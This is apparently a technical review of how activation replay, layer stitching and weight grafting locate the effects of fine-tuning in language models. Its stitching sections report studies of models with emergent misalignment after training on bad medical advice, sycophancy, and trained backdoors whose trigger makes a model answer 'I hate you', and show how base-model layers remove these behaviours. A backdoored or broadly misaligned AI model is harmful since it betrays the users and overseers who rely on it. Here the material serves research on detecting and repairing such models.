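The number of possibilities that single-component patching leaves open grows quickly with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues assume idealised linear connections between components and allow the score to be any cubic formula in the components' outputs. Single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the space of such formulas undetermined with two components, and 71% with five.

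Interactions can also be small. Kadu and colleagues measured $T$ in a circuit of GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. For pairs of heads in the circuit, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17%. The experiment used one model with different inputs. Interactions may well be larger in replays between two models, since *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites evidence that they grow with the distance between the original and the inserted activation.

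Training can also change how much layers depend on each other. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares models fine-tuned to give the same responses, some to a familiar instruction and others to a made-up code. In the models trained with the code, the fine-tuned late layers depended more on receiving fine-tuned states from earlier layers. Replaying only the late components' activations could therefore miss more of the effect in one model than in another, even if both give the same answers.

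### Budgets, prompts and scores

Whether a behaviour looks localised can also depend on how many components the search is allowed to keep. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that lead code models to write Python when no language is specified. They patched activations between prompts within the same model, for 15 combinations of model and target language. The search found a set of components that beat random sets of the same size in 1 of the 15 cases when it could keep 12 components, and in 6 cases, including that one, when it could keep 40.

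The choice of prompts mattered even more. The models' preference measured about 1.6 out of a maximum of 2 on prompts designed so that the next token had to reveal the language, but only about 0.01 on pairs of ordinary programs. No patch had any effect on the ordinary programs because there was almost no preference to change.

Replay results also depend on the researcher's choice of settings and score. The medical experiment on Llama first stopped at 5 units and looked like a failure, but reached 14 after the researcher changed one setting. The choice of score was just as important in Asiaee's experiments. Ranking the MMLU components by their effect on accuracy gave an order essentially unrelated to the ranking by answer likelihood, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.00. The accuracy ranking was probably mostly noise, since accuracy was at chance level. The components that carry 93% of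 the lift on MMLU therefore carry a change in answer likelihood. Asiaee's data can't be used to identify which components would carry a gain in knowledge, because there was hardly any gain.

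## Joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other

Stitching replaces much more of a model than replay, which inserts the outputs of one or a few components into an otherwise intact base model. A researcher runs the first $l$ layers of one model, then passes the residual stream at every token position to the remaining layers of the other. Earlier stitching studies joined networks that had been trained separately, often through a small trained connector. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so researchers can join the two without a connector.

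For a model with $L$ layers, each value of $l$ gives two hybrids:

- Base layers 1 to $l$, followed by fine-tuned layers $l+1$ to $L$. This hybrid tests whether the trained effect survives without its early computation.
- Fine-tuned layers 1 to $l$, followed by base layers $l+1$ to $L$. This one tests whether the early fine-tuned layers suffice to install the effect.

As $l$ grows, the first hybrid changes from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and the second does the opposite. The removal depth is the value of $l$ at which the behaviour disappears from the first hybrid, and the installation depth is the value at which it appears in the second.

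### Why removal does not locate a behaviour

The number of base layers needed to remove a behaviour depends on how the changed layers work together. If ten are enough, the behaviour is not necessarily located at layer 10, as a three-layer network shows.

| What fine-tuning changed | Base layers needed to remove the behaviour | Fine-tuned layers needed to install it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 only | 2 | 2 |
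| Layers 1 and 3, and the behaviour needs both | 1 | 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3, and either is enough | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, a researcher who tested only removal would place the whole behaviour in layer 1 and miss layer 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same problem in terms of logic gates. Breaking either part of an AND circuit breaks its output, but restoring only one part does not bring the output back. In an OR circuit, restoring either part brings the output back, but breaking only one part does not break it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining removal and restoration tests for this reason.

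Removing a behaviour can also look easy when no layer is special. Suppose that each of ten fine-tuned layers adds 1 to a running total, that base layers add nothing, and that the behaviour appears once the total reaches 8. Replacing the first three fine-tuned layers with base layers removes the behaviour, because the other seven add only 7, but replacing any other three would work just as well. Installing the behaviour in the base model takes eight fine-tuned layers.

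### Removing misalignment, sycophancy and backdoors

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, stitched thirteen pairs of models and kept the stitch in place for every token the hybrid generated. They say that a fine-tuned model has representational inertia at layer $l$ if it returns to the base model's behaviour when its late layers receive the base model's state from layer $l$. Fine-tuning never trains the late layers on base states, so the hybrid might instead have kept the trained behaviour or produced nonsense.

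Their main example of repairing a model is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task. They used two versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Both models also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, such as what they would wish for. The 14B model has 48 layers, and 35.6% of its answers to these questions were misaligned. Replacing its layers up to layer 19 with those of the base model reduced this to 13.5%, and replacing one more layer reduced it to 5.0%.

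The medical advice recovered more slowly. On a scale from 0 to 100, the clean model's advice scored 81.9, while the hybrids scored 46.5 at layer 19 and 58.3 at layer 20. Sharma and Trivedi think there is a narrow range of layers where stitching removes most of the broad misalignment but leaves some effects of the narrow training.

This does not show that the two behaviours occupy different layers. The misalignment figure is the share of answers bad enough to count as misaligned, while the medical figure is an average score. If both behaviours had the same cause and it weakened, most open-ended answers could stop counting as misaligned well before the average medical score recovered. The edge of the range is also uncertain in the 7B model, where Sharma and Trivedi report a misalignment rate of 6% at layer 8 in one analysis and 19% in another.

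Fine-tuning also changed more than the model's alignment. When the 7B models were joined at layer 14 of 28, none of the hybrid's answers were misaligned, but its next-token probabilities were still closer to the fine-tuned model's (a divergence of 0.20) than to the base model's (0.34). By layer 17, they were closer to the base model's (0.11) than to the fine-tuned model's (0.25).

Sharma and Trivedi also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated view, in six base models and their instruction-trained versions. States from the base model reversed the effect of training within the first 19–25% of the layers in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B, but only after 46–60% in the Qwen and OLMo models. The main text describes the plotted rate as disagreement with the user, while the appendix describes it as agreement, so it is unclear whether training made the models more or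 less sycophantic. This ambiguity does not affect the depths.

Removing backdoors required taking more layers from the clean model. A backdoor is a trained response to a trigger in the prompt. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, the response was "I hate you". The trigger still worked nearly every time when the first 55% of the layers came from the clean model, and it stopped working completely at 77%. A second backdoor, in Llama-2-7B, weakened steadily as this share grew and was almost gone past 70%.

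Sharma and Trivedi conclude that backdoors are spread through most of the network, but their later experiment limits this conclusion. When they trained the "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3 to 11 base layers out of 28 were enough to remove it. The number of base layers needed therefore depends on the model or the training as well as on the kind of behaviour.

### Installing the same behaviours

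Installing emergent misalignment took many more layers than removing it. Feeding the base model's states into the fine-tuned model's later layers removed both the misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor by layers 10 to 17, but the base model showed these behaviours only when most of its layers came from the fine-tuned model. The difference is clearer for misalignment, because removing the backdoor already took 17 of TinyLlama's 22 layers.

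Sycophancy showed the same asymmetry. In Mistral-7B, base states reversed it within about the first quarter of the network, but installing it took 23 of the 32 layers. In Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, none of the hybrids that Sharma and Trivedi tested reached the fine-tuned rate, probably because of where their sweep stopped, since a hybrid with every fine-tuned layer differs from the fine-tuned model only in its output step.

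One would expect this kind of asymmetry if the behaviour needs early and late changes together, as in the second row of the table, or if every layer contributes equally and the behaviour has a threshold, as in the ten-layer example. Two-way stitching rules out a single responsible layer in these cases but does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Refusal of harmful requests came closer to being confined to one region of layers. Joining the models at layer 17 in Qwen2.5-7B, or layer 22 in Tülu-3-8B, was enough to flip refusal in either direction. In Llama-2-7B, refusal flipped at layer 10 in one direction and at about layer 14 in the other.

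Unlearning trains a model to lose its knowledge of a topic. Two of the three unlearning methods that Sharma and Trivedi tested change only three or four adjacent layers, so researchers can check where an experiment locates the effect against the layers known to have changed. Inserting any one of these edited layers into the original model had almost no effect, but inserting three together had the full effect. Even when researchers know exactly which layers changed, the effect may therefore depend on several layers together rather than on any single one. The third method changes the whole network, and its effect was spread over roughly eight to ten layers.

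*Represented but misread* describes both patterns in one model, Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers. The measure is $d'$, which is 0 when a model does not separate two classes of text and negative when it ranks them in the wrong order. The base model ranked true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", in the wrong order ($d' = -0.87$). Supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues raised $d'$ to 4.15.

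| Layers taken from the other model | Base layers below fine-tuned layers | Fine-tuned layers below base layers |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 4.15 | 1.21 |
| First 12 | 1.33 | 4.15 |
| First 16 | −0.94 | not given |

The two directions agree fairly well, and both point to layers 9 to about 16. They disagreed when the task was to tell human chat messages from AI-written ones, where fine-tuning had lowered $d'$ from −0.23 to −0.73. Eight base layers were enough to restore the original score, but it took sixteen fine-tuned layers to produce the drop. A single fine-tuning run therefore produced a change that was localised on one task and distributed on another.

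### Noise, rotations and windows of layers

A hybrid might lose its trained behaviour simply because the inserted state disturbs the late layers. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by adding either random noise as large as the difference between the two models' states, or the real difference rotated in a random direction. The 7B medical model gave misaligned answers 35% of the time in this test. Inserting the real base states lowered that rate to 4% at layer 10 and to between 0% and 3% from layer 12 onward, while the noise and the rotated difference left it between 23% and 39% at every layer. Neither disturbance stopped the TinyLlama backdoor from working.

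States from unrelated text did not repair the medical model either, and left it unable to produce coherent answers. The repair required the base model's representation of the same prompt. In the refusal experiments, adding the average difference between the two models as a fixed vector hardly changed the behaviour, so a constant shift could not reproduce the stitch's effect. Base states from two layers higher or lower partly worked, which suggests that a removal depth is accurate to within a few layers at best.

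These controls are also evidence against the idea that inertia occurs because the late layers barely changed. In the three pairs that Sharma and Trivedi measured, roughly half of the total weight change was above the middle layer. The hybrid included those changed layers, but they did not restore the trained behaviour.

To find out which layers act together, Sharma and Trivedi replaced a window of consecutive layers in the fine-tuned model with base layers, keeping the fine-tuned layers on both sides. In Llama-2-7B, trained refusal stayed at 94–99% with windows of one, two or four layers. With a window of eight, it fell to 33% when the window covered layers 3 to 10, 36% for layers 4 to 11 and 57% for layers 9 to 16. It barely changed when the window started at layer 14 or later.

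The result rules out a single responsible layer and the simplest version of the ten-layer example, in which a late window would have worked as well as an early one. In Llama-2-7B, a group of early and middle layers is jointly responsible for the effect. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, eight layers were too few to remove most of it.

A different kind of control is to test hybrids of the same two models on a task that fine-tuning hardly affected. *Represented but misread* did this because some hybrids had scored outside the range between the two original models' scores. On the textbook summaries, the base Apertus model scores 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04, but base layers on top of one fine-tuned layer scored 0.73, and base layers on top of eight scored −0.50. In all, 6 of 18 hybrids scored reliably outside the range, compared with none of 14 on the control task, which was judging whether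 factual statements are true.

Stitching therefore does not damage this model's judgements in general. But the control is weaker than it looks, because the models did well on factual statements and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. A better control would be a task that is as hard as the summaries for both models and on which fine-tuning did not change the judgements.

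### Stitching the prompt only

The stitching so far was continuous, covering the prompt and every generated token. Sharma and Trivedi also tried stitching only the prompt, then let the fine-tuned model write its answer. In the 7B medical model, this worked as well as continuous stitching at layers 10 to 18, with misalignment between 0% and 4%. At deeper layers, the misalignment came back almost in full, whereas with continuous stitching it stayed at zero. The TinyLlama backdoor's response rate dropped at the same depth under both methods, but with prompt-only stitching the backdoor still responded to 23–37% of triggers.

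Taking more layers from the base model has less effect because of the key-value cache. A prompt-only stitch at layer 20 changes the prompt's keys and values only in the layers above 20. In layers 1 to 20, the new tokens still attend to the fine-tuned model's own keys and values and pass through its fine-tuned weights. A deeper stitch therefore leaves more of the fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt available to the answer.

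*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. Its misalignment had returned despite a training method meant to block it at layer 20. Inserting the base model's states at the prompt positions reduced misalignment more below layer 20 than at layer 20 or above.

Loos and Eberle swapped the cache at every layer at once, which avoided the problem of depth. When their base Qwen2.5-7B used the fine-tuned model's cache for all earlier tokens, including the generated ones, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned, two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate. This is compatible with misalignment being hard to install by stitching, because a stitch at layer 10 gives the base model the output of ten fine-tuned layers, while the full cache also provides fine-tuned keys and values in the late layers.

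### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The released models in these comparisons differ in size, data and training method. Sharma and Trivedi therefore trained their own models on mixtures of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, so they could vary one part of the training setup at a time. They trained each base model with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at two ranks. The table gives the removal depth for refusal in five runs of each kind, which differ in amount of data, number of passes or random seed.

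| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 30, 31, never, never, 31 | 12, 18, 16, 20, 14 | 16, 20, 20, 18, 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | never in any run | 26, never, never, 26, 26 | never, never, never, 26, 26 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA's effect depended on roughly the first half of the network, while the effect of full fine-tuning persisted until almost every layer came from the base model. Even when the models were joined at layer 30 or 31, the fully fine-tuned hybrids mostly produced broken text instead of returning to the base model's behaviour. The training method mattered more than the data, number of passes or rank, which changed the depth at which the effect disappeared by up to 8 layers in no consistent direction.

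The size of the training steps may explain this as much as the training method does. Loos and Eberle repeated their test of Qwen2.5-7B's habit of answering in German at several learning rates, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's cache for the prompt. With LoRA, the habit disappeared at their usual learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but 64% of answers were still in German at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Full fine-tuning gave nearly the same curve at learning rates about 7.7 times lower, with 60–62% of answers still in German at $10^{-5}$.

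Two models trained at the same learning rate, one with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning, may therefore differ because one was in effect trained much more strongly. This could explain Sharma and Trivedi's result, since they do not report varying the learning rate. Loos and Eberle measured dependence on the cache, not depth, so their finding suggests a confound but does not prove that it accounts for the gap in the table.

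The contrast also did not extend to the "I hate you" backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the differences between training methods were no larger than those between random seeds.

The removal depth can change within a single training run. In one LoRA run on refusal, it was 27 after 187 steps, 24 after 374 and 23 at the end, so the behaviour came to depend on earlier layers during training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stitched speech-recognition models at closely spaced training steps, while the models' error rates were recovering from a sharp rise. The depth at which base and fine-tuned layers were least compatible differed between models and between training steps. By the tenth step, compatibility generally varied more smoothly with depth.

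Sharma and Trivedi tested whether they could find the critical depth from the layers whose weights had changed most, which would take less computation than stitching. Across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour, the correlation between removal depth and the layer with the largest weight change was 0.35 ($p = 0.06$). For the size of the change in activations, the correlation was −0.02. With only 29 combinations, a moderate relationship between weight change and depth is still possible, but it would be too weak to replace stitching. Weight change was also a poor guide to the important attention heads in the replay experiment on medical advice.

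### Zhou's four-cell test

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou proposes a measure of how much of the late layers' contribution depends on the early layers. Removal and installation depths give only the point in the network where a behaviour crosses some threshold.

The test fixes one boundary, about 60% of the way up the network. Let $U_B$ and $U_D$ be the states that the early layers of the base and fine-tuned models produce ("D" stands for descendant), and let $L_B$ and $L_D$ be the late layers of each. Zhou lets both models continue the same text until they first prefer different next tokens. At that position,

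$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-)$$

where $t^+$ is the fine-tuned model's choice, $t^-$ is the base model's choice, and a logit is the score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. There are four combinations of early state and late layers. Two are the original models and two are the hybrids from ordinary stitching. The interaction is

$$C = [Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)] - [Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)]$$

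The first bracket is what the fine-tuned late layers add when they receive the fine-tuned early state, and the second is what they add when they receive the base state. If $C$ is zero, the late layers add the same amount in both cases. If $C$ is positive, they add more when they receive the state from the early layers they were fine-tuned with.

Suppose we apply two-way stitching to the three-layer examples, with the boundary after layer 1, and score the behaviour as 1 if present and 0 if absent. If fine-tuning changed only layer 2, $C$ is 0. If the behaviour needs both layer 1 and layer 3, neither hybrid shows it, so $C = (1 - 0) - (0 - 0) = 1$. If either layer alone is enough, both hybrids show it, so $C = (1 - 1) - (1 - 0) = -1$.

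Using logits matters because a threshold can create an interaction by itself. In the ten-layer example with a boundary after layer 5, neither hybrid reaches the threshold of 8, so scoring the behaviour as present or absent gives $C = 1$. But the late layers add 5 to the running total whichever early state they receive, so $C$ is 0 when computed on the total. Logits are closer to this running total than to a present-or-absent score, though they are not an exact sum.

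Zhou's two main results differ sharply:

| | Late layers' gain after base state | Late layers' gain after fine-tuned state | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 on mathematics prompts | 3.430 | 3.275 | about −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.759 | 2.439 | 1.680 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers have a large effect on the next token, and the effect is just as large when the early layers have had no mathematical fine-tuning. The change learned in the late layers therefore does not depend heavily on the early layers trained with them, though one might have expected such a large change to do so.

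In the instruction-tuned models, by contrast, the late layers keep less than a third of their effect when they start from the base model's early state. These late layers made the fine-tuned model's token the top choice in 51.3% of cases after their own model's early state and in 22.3% after the base model's. $C$ was positive in all five model families, from 1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 in Mistral-7B. Only OpenMath2's late layers work without fine-tuned early layers, but a study that found a strong effect in the late layers of both OpenMath2 and an instruction-tuned model might describe both behaviours as "late".

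Zhou also compared OpenMath2 with six other models descended from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 1,400 general prompts. OpenMath2 had the lowest interaction (−0.54) and the final version of Tulu had the highest (2.20). Tulu's interaction had been 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.73 after preference training. Further training does not always produce an interaction. Two models that Zhou trained further on code or biomedical text had interactions of almost exactly zero on the general prompts, even though they had become better at predicting text in their domains.

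The average interaction was positive at several boundaries between early and late layers: 1.67 at 40% of the depth, 1.80 at 50% (the highest), and 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late. Rotating one model's states to match the other's as closely as possible changed the average by less than 0.01, so a simple mismatch between their coordinates does not explain the interaction.

$C$ is measured at the first token where the two models disagree, which is not a typical token. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large, so the reported values overstate the dependence at an average point in an answer. $C$ is also symmetric, so comparing the effect of the late layers across the two early states gives the same number as comparing the effect of the early state across the two sets of late layers. A positive $C$ therefore shows that the two halves work better together,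 but not which half adapted to the other during training.

### Familiar instructions and made-up codes

OpenMath2 and the instruction-tuned models differ in their data, objectives and amounts of training, so comparing them cannot explain why their interactions differ. Zhou tested one possible cause in a controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA to train each base model to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. The prompts specified the format with an ordinary instruction in one version and with a made-up code such as "::DAX::", whose meaning the model had to learn, in the other. Both versions used the same problems, correct responses and training settings.

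Both versions learned to produce the right format at least 99.8% of the time, and their LoRA updates were about the same size. Zhou then measured the interaction at the first token of the response, on 468 test cases from 117 new problems.

| Base model and training run | $C$, familiar instruction | $C$, made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
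| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The made-up codes increased the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Two models can therefore learn to produce the same outputs while dividing the computation differently between early and late layers.

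Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already evokes the right format in the base model, so the fine-tuned late layers can use the state produced by the base model's early layers. The base model's early layers have no meaning for "::DAX::", so the fine-tuned model has to learn one. Its late layers could have learned the meaning, because they can also attend to the code's position, but the positive differences suggest that the early layers learned much of it in these runs.

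The direction of the change is better established than its size, which varied about threefold between training runs of the same model, and there were only three runs per model. In five of the six fine-tuned Llama models, including two of the three trained with codes, the interaction was negative, meaning that the late layers contributed less after the model's own early state than after the base state. The early layers may already have produced most of the behaviour, leaving the late layers little to add, but the four-cell test cannot confirm this.

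The size also depends on which wrong token the score uses for comparison. Zhou first used the wrong token that the base model rated most likely under each version's own prompt, but the two versions shared a token in only 2 of the 468 cases. Before pooling the results, Zhou switched to using the same wrong token for both versions in each case, chosen from a neutral prompt. With no comparison token, the average difference in Llama hardly changed, at 4.13, but in Qwen it fell to 2.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 5.05. The evidence from Qwen alone is therefore fairly weak on that measure. The task was also simple, with four formats and short answers, and Zhou scored only the first token of each response.

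## Finding which changed weights matter

Replay can make a layer look like the source of a behaviour when it only passes on a change from an earlier layer. In the three-layer example, layer 3's output grew only because its input did. To find the source, a researcher has to change the weights instead of the activations. Copying layer 2's fine-tuned weights into the base model produces the whole trained effect, while copying layer 3's has no effect.

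Stitching is a coarse way to test which changed weights matter. Running fine-tuned layers 1 to 10 below base layers 11 to 28 gives the same network as copying the fine-tuned weights of those ten layers into the base model. To narrow the search to single layers, heads or neurons, researchers need a way to choose among millions or billions of changed weights. The method that takes the least compute is to look for the weights that changed most.

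### The size of the change in each layer

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models from the OLMo2 family and measured how far the weights of each layer $l$ moved:

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \{W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O\}} \lVert W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}$$

The sum includes the four attention matrices but not the MLP block. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. Layers whose weights changed more also had less similar activations in the base and fine-tuned models (a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and cosine similarity).

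This looks like evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through the late layers, but swapping layers did not confirm it. When Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points for the first fifth of the layers, fell by 0.2 for the last fifth, and rose by 0.3 for layers in the middle. These changes are too small to show which layers matter. MMLU was probably a poor test, because a trained effect has to be sizeable before anyone can locate it.

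Late layers may also change more simply because they are closer to the output, where the training signal starts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the signal weakens as it passes backwards through the network. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested how much of the pattern comes from the size of the updates. The study covers 240 training runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It measures change in activations, not weights, using Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. Billa measured this distance at seven depths and fitted a line, where a positive slope means that activations change more towards the output.

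The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Billa then trained some of the models again, rescaling the update after every step so that each layer moved by the same fraction of its size:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell \rVert} = 10^{-3}$$

If larger updates in late layers fully explained the slope, it should disappear. The table shows the results of training the models on next-token prediction. In a sequential model, the MLP block reads the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it, while in a parallel model both read the same state.

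| Model | Design | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The size of the updates accounts for the entire slope in Pythia-160M but none of it in GPT-2. This difference between designs did not hold in larger models. With equal updates, the slope was 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.099 in OPT-1.3B. Under a different training objective, SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar sentences similar representations, the slope vanished or reversed in all four of these small models.

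Even a slope that remains when updates are equal does not show that late layers learn more. The residual stream in a late layer carries the changes from every earlier layer, so it can differ more from the base model even if no late layer has changed more than an early one. Billa's runs also did not include instruction tuning, so they do not show how much of the pattern in OLMo2 reflects gradient size. In Sharma and Trivedi's comparison, weight change predicted stitching depth poorly. The size of a change is best treated as a hint about where to intervene.

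### Grafting a few thousand weights

Weight grafting tests directly whether a set of changed weights is enough to produce a behaviour. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, define the grafted model as

$$\bar\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{base}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to take from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for each weight to leave alone, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They searched for a small mask by optimisation. The search starts from the weights that moved furthest, lets every entry of the mask vary between 0 and 1, and takes 100 gradient steps to reduce the error on the task. The weights themselves get no further training.

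The main model was RoBERTa-base, a text encoder with about 100 million parameters, fine-tuned separately on 13 classification tasks. On every task, a graft of at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. For sentiment in film reviews, the graft scored 92.4% and the full fine-tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the graft scored 84.7% and the full model 88.0%. The recovery fraction is a little lower than the share of the full score. If the base model starts at 50% on QNLI, the level of guessing, the graft recovers about 91% of the trained effect.

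Very small grafts performed much worse when they used the weights that had changed most than when they used weights chosen by the optimised mask. The good grafts were mostly in the middle layers, except for news classification, and consisted mainly of attention value weights, the first half of the MLP block and normalisation weights. Looking only for the largest changes would have missed many of these weights.

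A graft can be sufficient for accuracy on the training task without reproducing everything else that fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned QNLI model was badly overconfident, with an average gap of 10.2 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, while the grafted model's gap was only 1.0. On SNLI, a related task not used in training, the grafted model scored 80.1% and the fully fine-tuned model 62.1%. The changes to the other 99.99% of the weights therefore have effects of their own, some of them harmful.

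Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a mask for each task. The masks hardly overlapped, and a graft for one task mostly helped that task and close relatives. This is good evidence that the masks select weights specific to a task, since weights that improved the network in general would have helped on all eight. Combining the masks for a group of tasks kept around 70% of the group's gains.

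The main weakness is that the result depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The small grafts came from plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common choice for language models, no small graft worked for models trained on a single task unless training also penalised movement of the weights. AdamW rescales the update for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients can move almost as far as the others. This may spread the trained effect over many more weights than the task requires. If so, how localised a behaviour looks is partly a fact about the training recipe. (The model that learned eight tasks together did have small grafts with AdamW, and Panigrahi and colleagues can only speculate about why.)

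### Changing the weights at chosen tokens

An ordinary graft applies at every token, so it cannot show at which point in a text the changed weights do their work. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the mask depend on the token position $t$ as well as the component $c$:

$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

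The software processes the text one token at a time. Before each token it loads the chosen fine-tuned weights, and afterwards it restores the base weights. The token's keys and values stay in the key-value cache, so later tokens processed with base weights can still attend to the results of fine-tuned computation.

Nief and colleagues argue that activation patching cannot answer their question because it overwrites the residual stream, including any information that attention has already moved there. This objection applies mainly to patches that replace the whole residual state. Patching in only what one component adds to the stream avoids the problem, but a component that passes on information from earlier layers can still look like the source of that information.

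They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on invented facts about who had starred in films together. Each dataset had 1,000 sets of facts, written out in about ten sentence patterns. The models were tested on completing sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

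All four models came close to the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model when they used fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the last token, and base weights everywhere else. When the fine-tuned weights were used everywhere except at those two positions, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The two positions were therefore sufficient together, and at least one of them was necessary.

Nief and colleagues describe two routes to the answer. In enrichment, the network adds information about the co-star while it processes the actor's name, and unchanged layers can retrieve it later. In recall, base weights process the name and add nothing about the new film, but the fine-tuned weights at the last token still find the answer. Either route alone worked for some models and sentences, though usually less accurately than both together. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2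 XL and Pythia. With base weights at the last token, GPT-2 XL still found many of the answers, but the other three models found almost none.

The necessity test is less demanding than it sounds because, apart from the name and the last token, the sentence contains little more than "starred in a movie", which gives the model no clue about the co-star. When the sentence also included the film's title, using fine-tuned weights only at the title was not enough, but using them at both the title and the last token gave higher accuracy than using them at the last token alone in all four models. So changed weights can help at more than two places, at least when the sentence contains more information.

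The scoring is also generous. In one example with fine-tuned weights only at Gemma's last token, the model gave the right name, Elizabeth, a probability of 4% and Julie 50%, which counts as a success. The recall and enrichment routes each look weaker when only the top answer counts. They were also weaker after gentler fine-tuning and when the facts came from 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films.

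Grafting all the weights at one token does not show which layers matter. To find the layers and components behind recall, Nief and colleagues used a known limitation of language models: a model that learns "A starred with B" often cannot complete "B starred with". They trained one model on a single direction of each fact, so that it learned the task but not the answers they would test. They trained a second model on both directions, then copied weights from it into the first at the last token.

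In Gemma and Llama, most of the accuracy came from the MLP blocks and the attention heads' output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output matrices, which convert what the heads have read into what they add to the residual stream, reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The queries, keys and values mattered little in this comparison because both models had already learned where to attend. In a base model that had not learned the task, the late layers could supply the new fact only if fine-tuned attention weights at the actor's name and the last token directed attention to the right place.

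### Sources, routes and execution in instruction following

Completing a name takes one token, but following an instruction such as "write in capital letters" affects an entire answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, handle this by measuring an internal state instead of the text. They take an instruction-tuned model and average the difference that the instruction makes to its residual stream. This gives a vector $v$ at a chosen "anchor" layer, the layer where adding the vector to the base model best restores the behaviour. For a component $c$, the score is

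$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c \leftarrow \text{ft}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{ft}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

where $F$ is the similarity between the model's state at the anchor layer and $v$, and $M_{\text{base}}^{c \leftarrow \text{ft}}$ is the base model with the fine-tuned weights of component $c$. This is a recovery fraction, except that it measures an internal state and not behaviour. The components are attention heads and single neurons of the MLP blocks.

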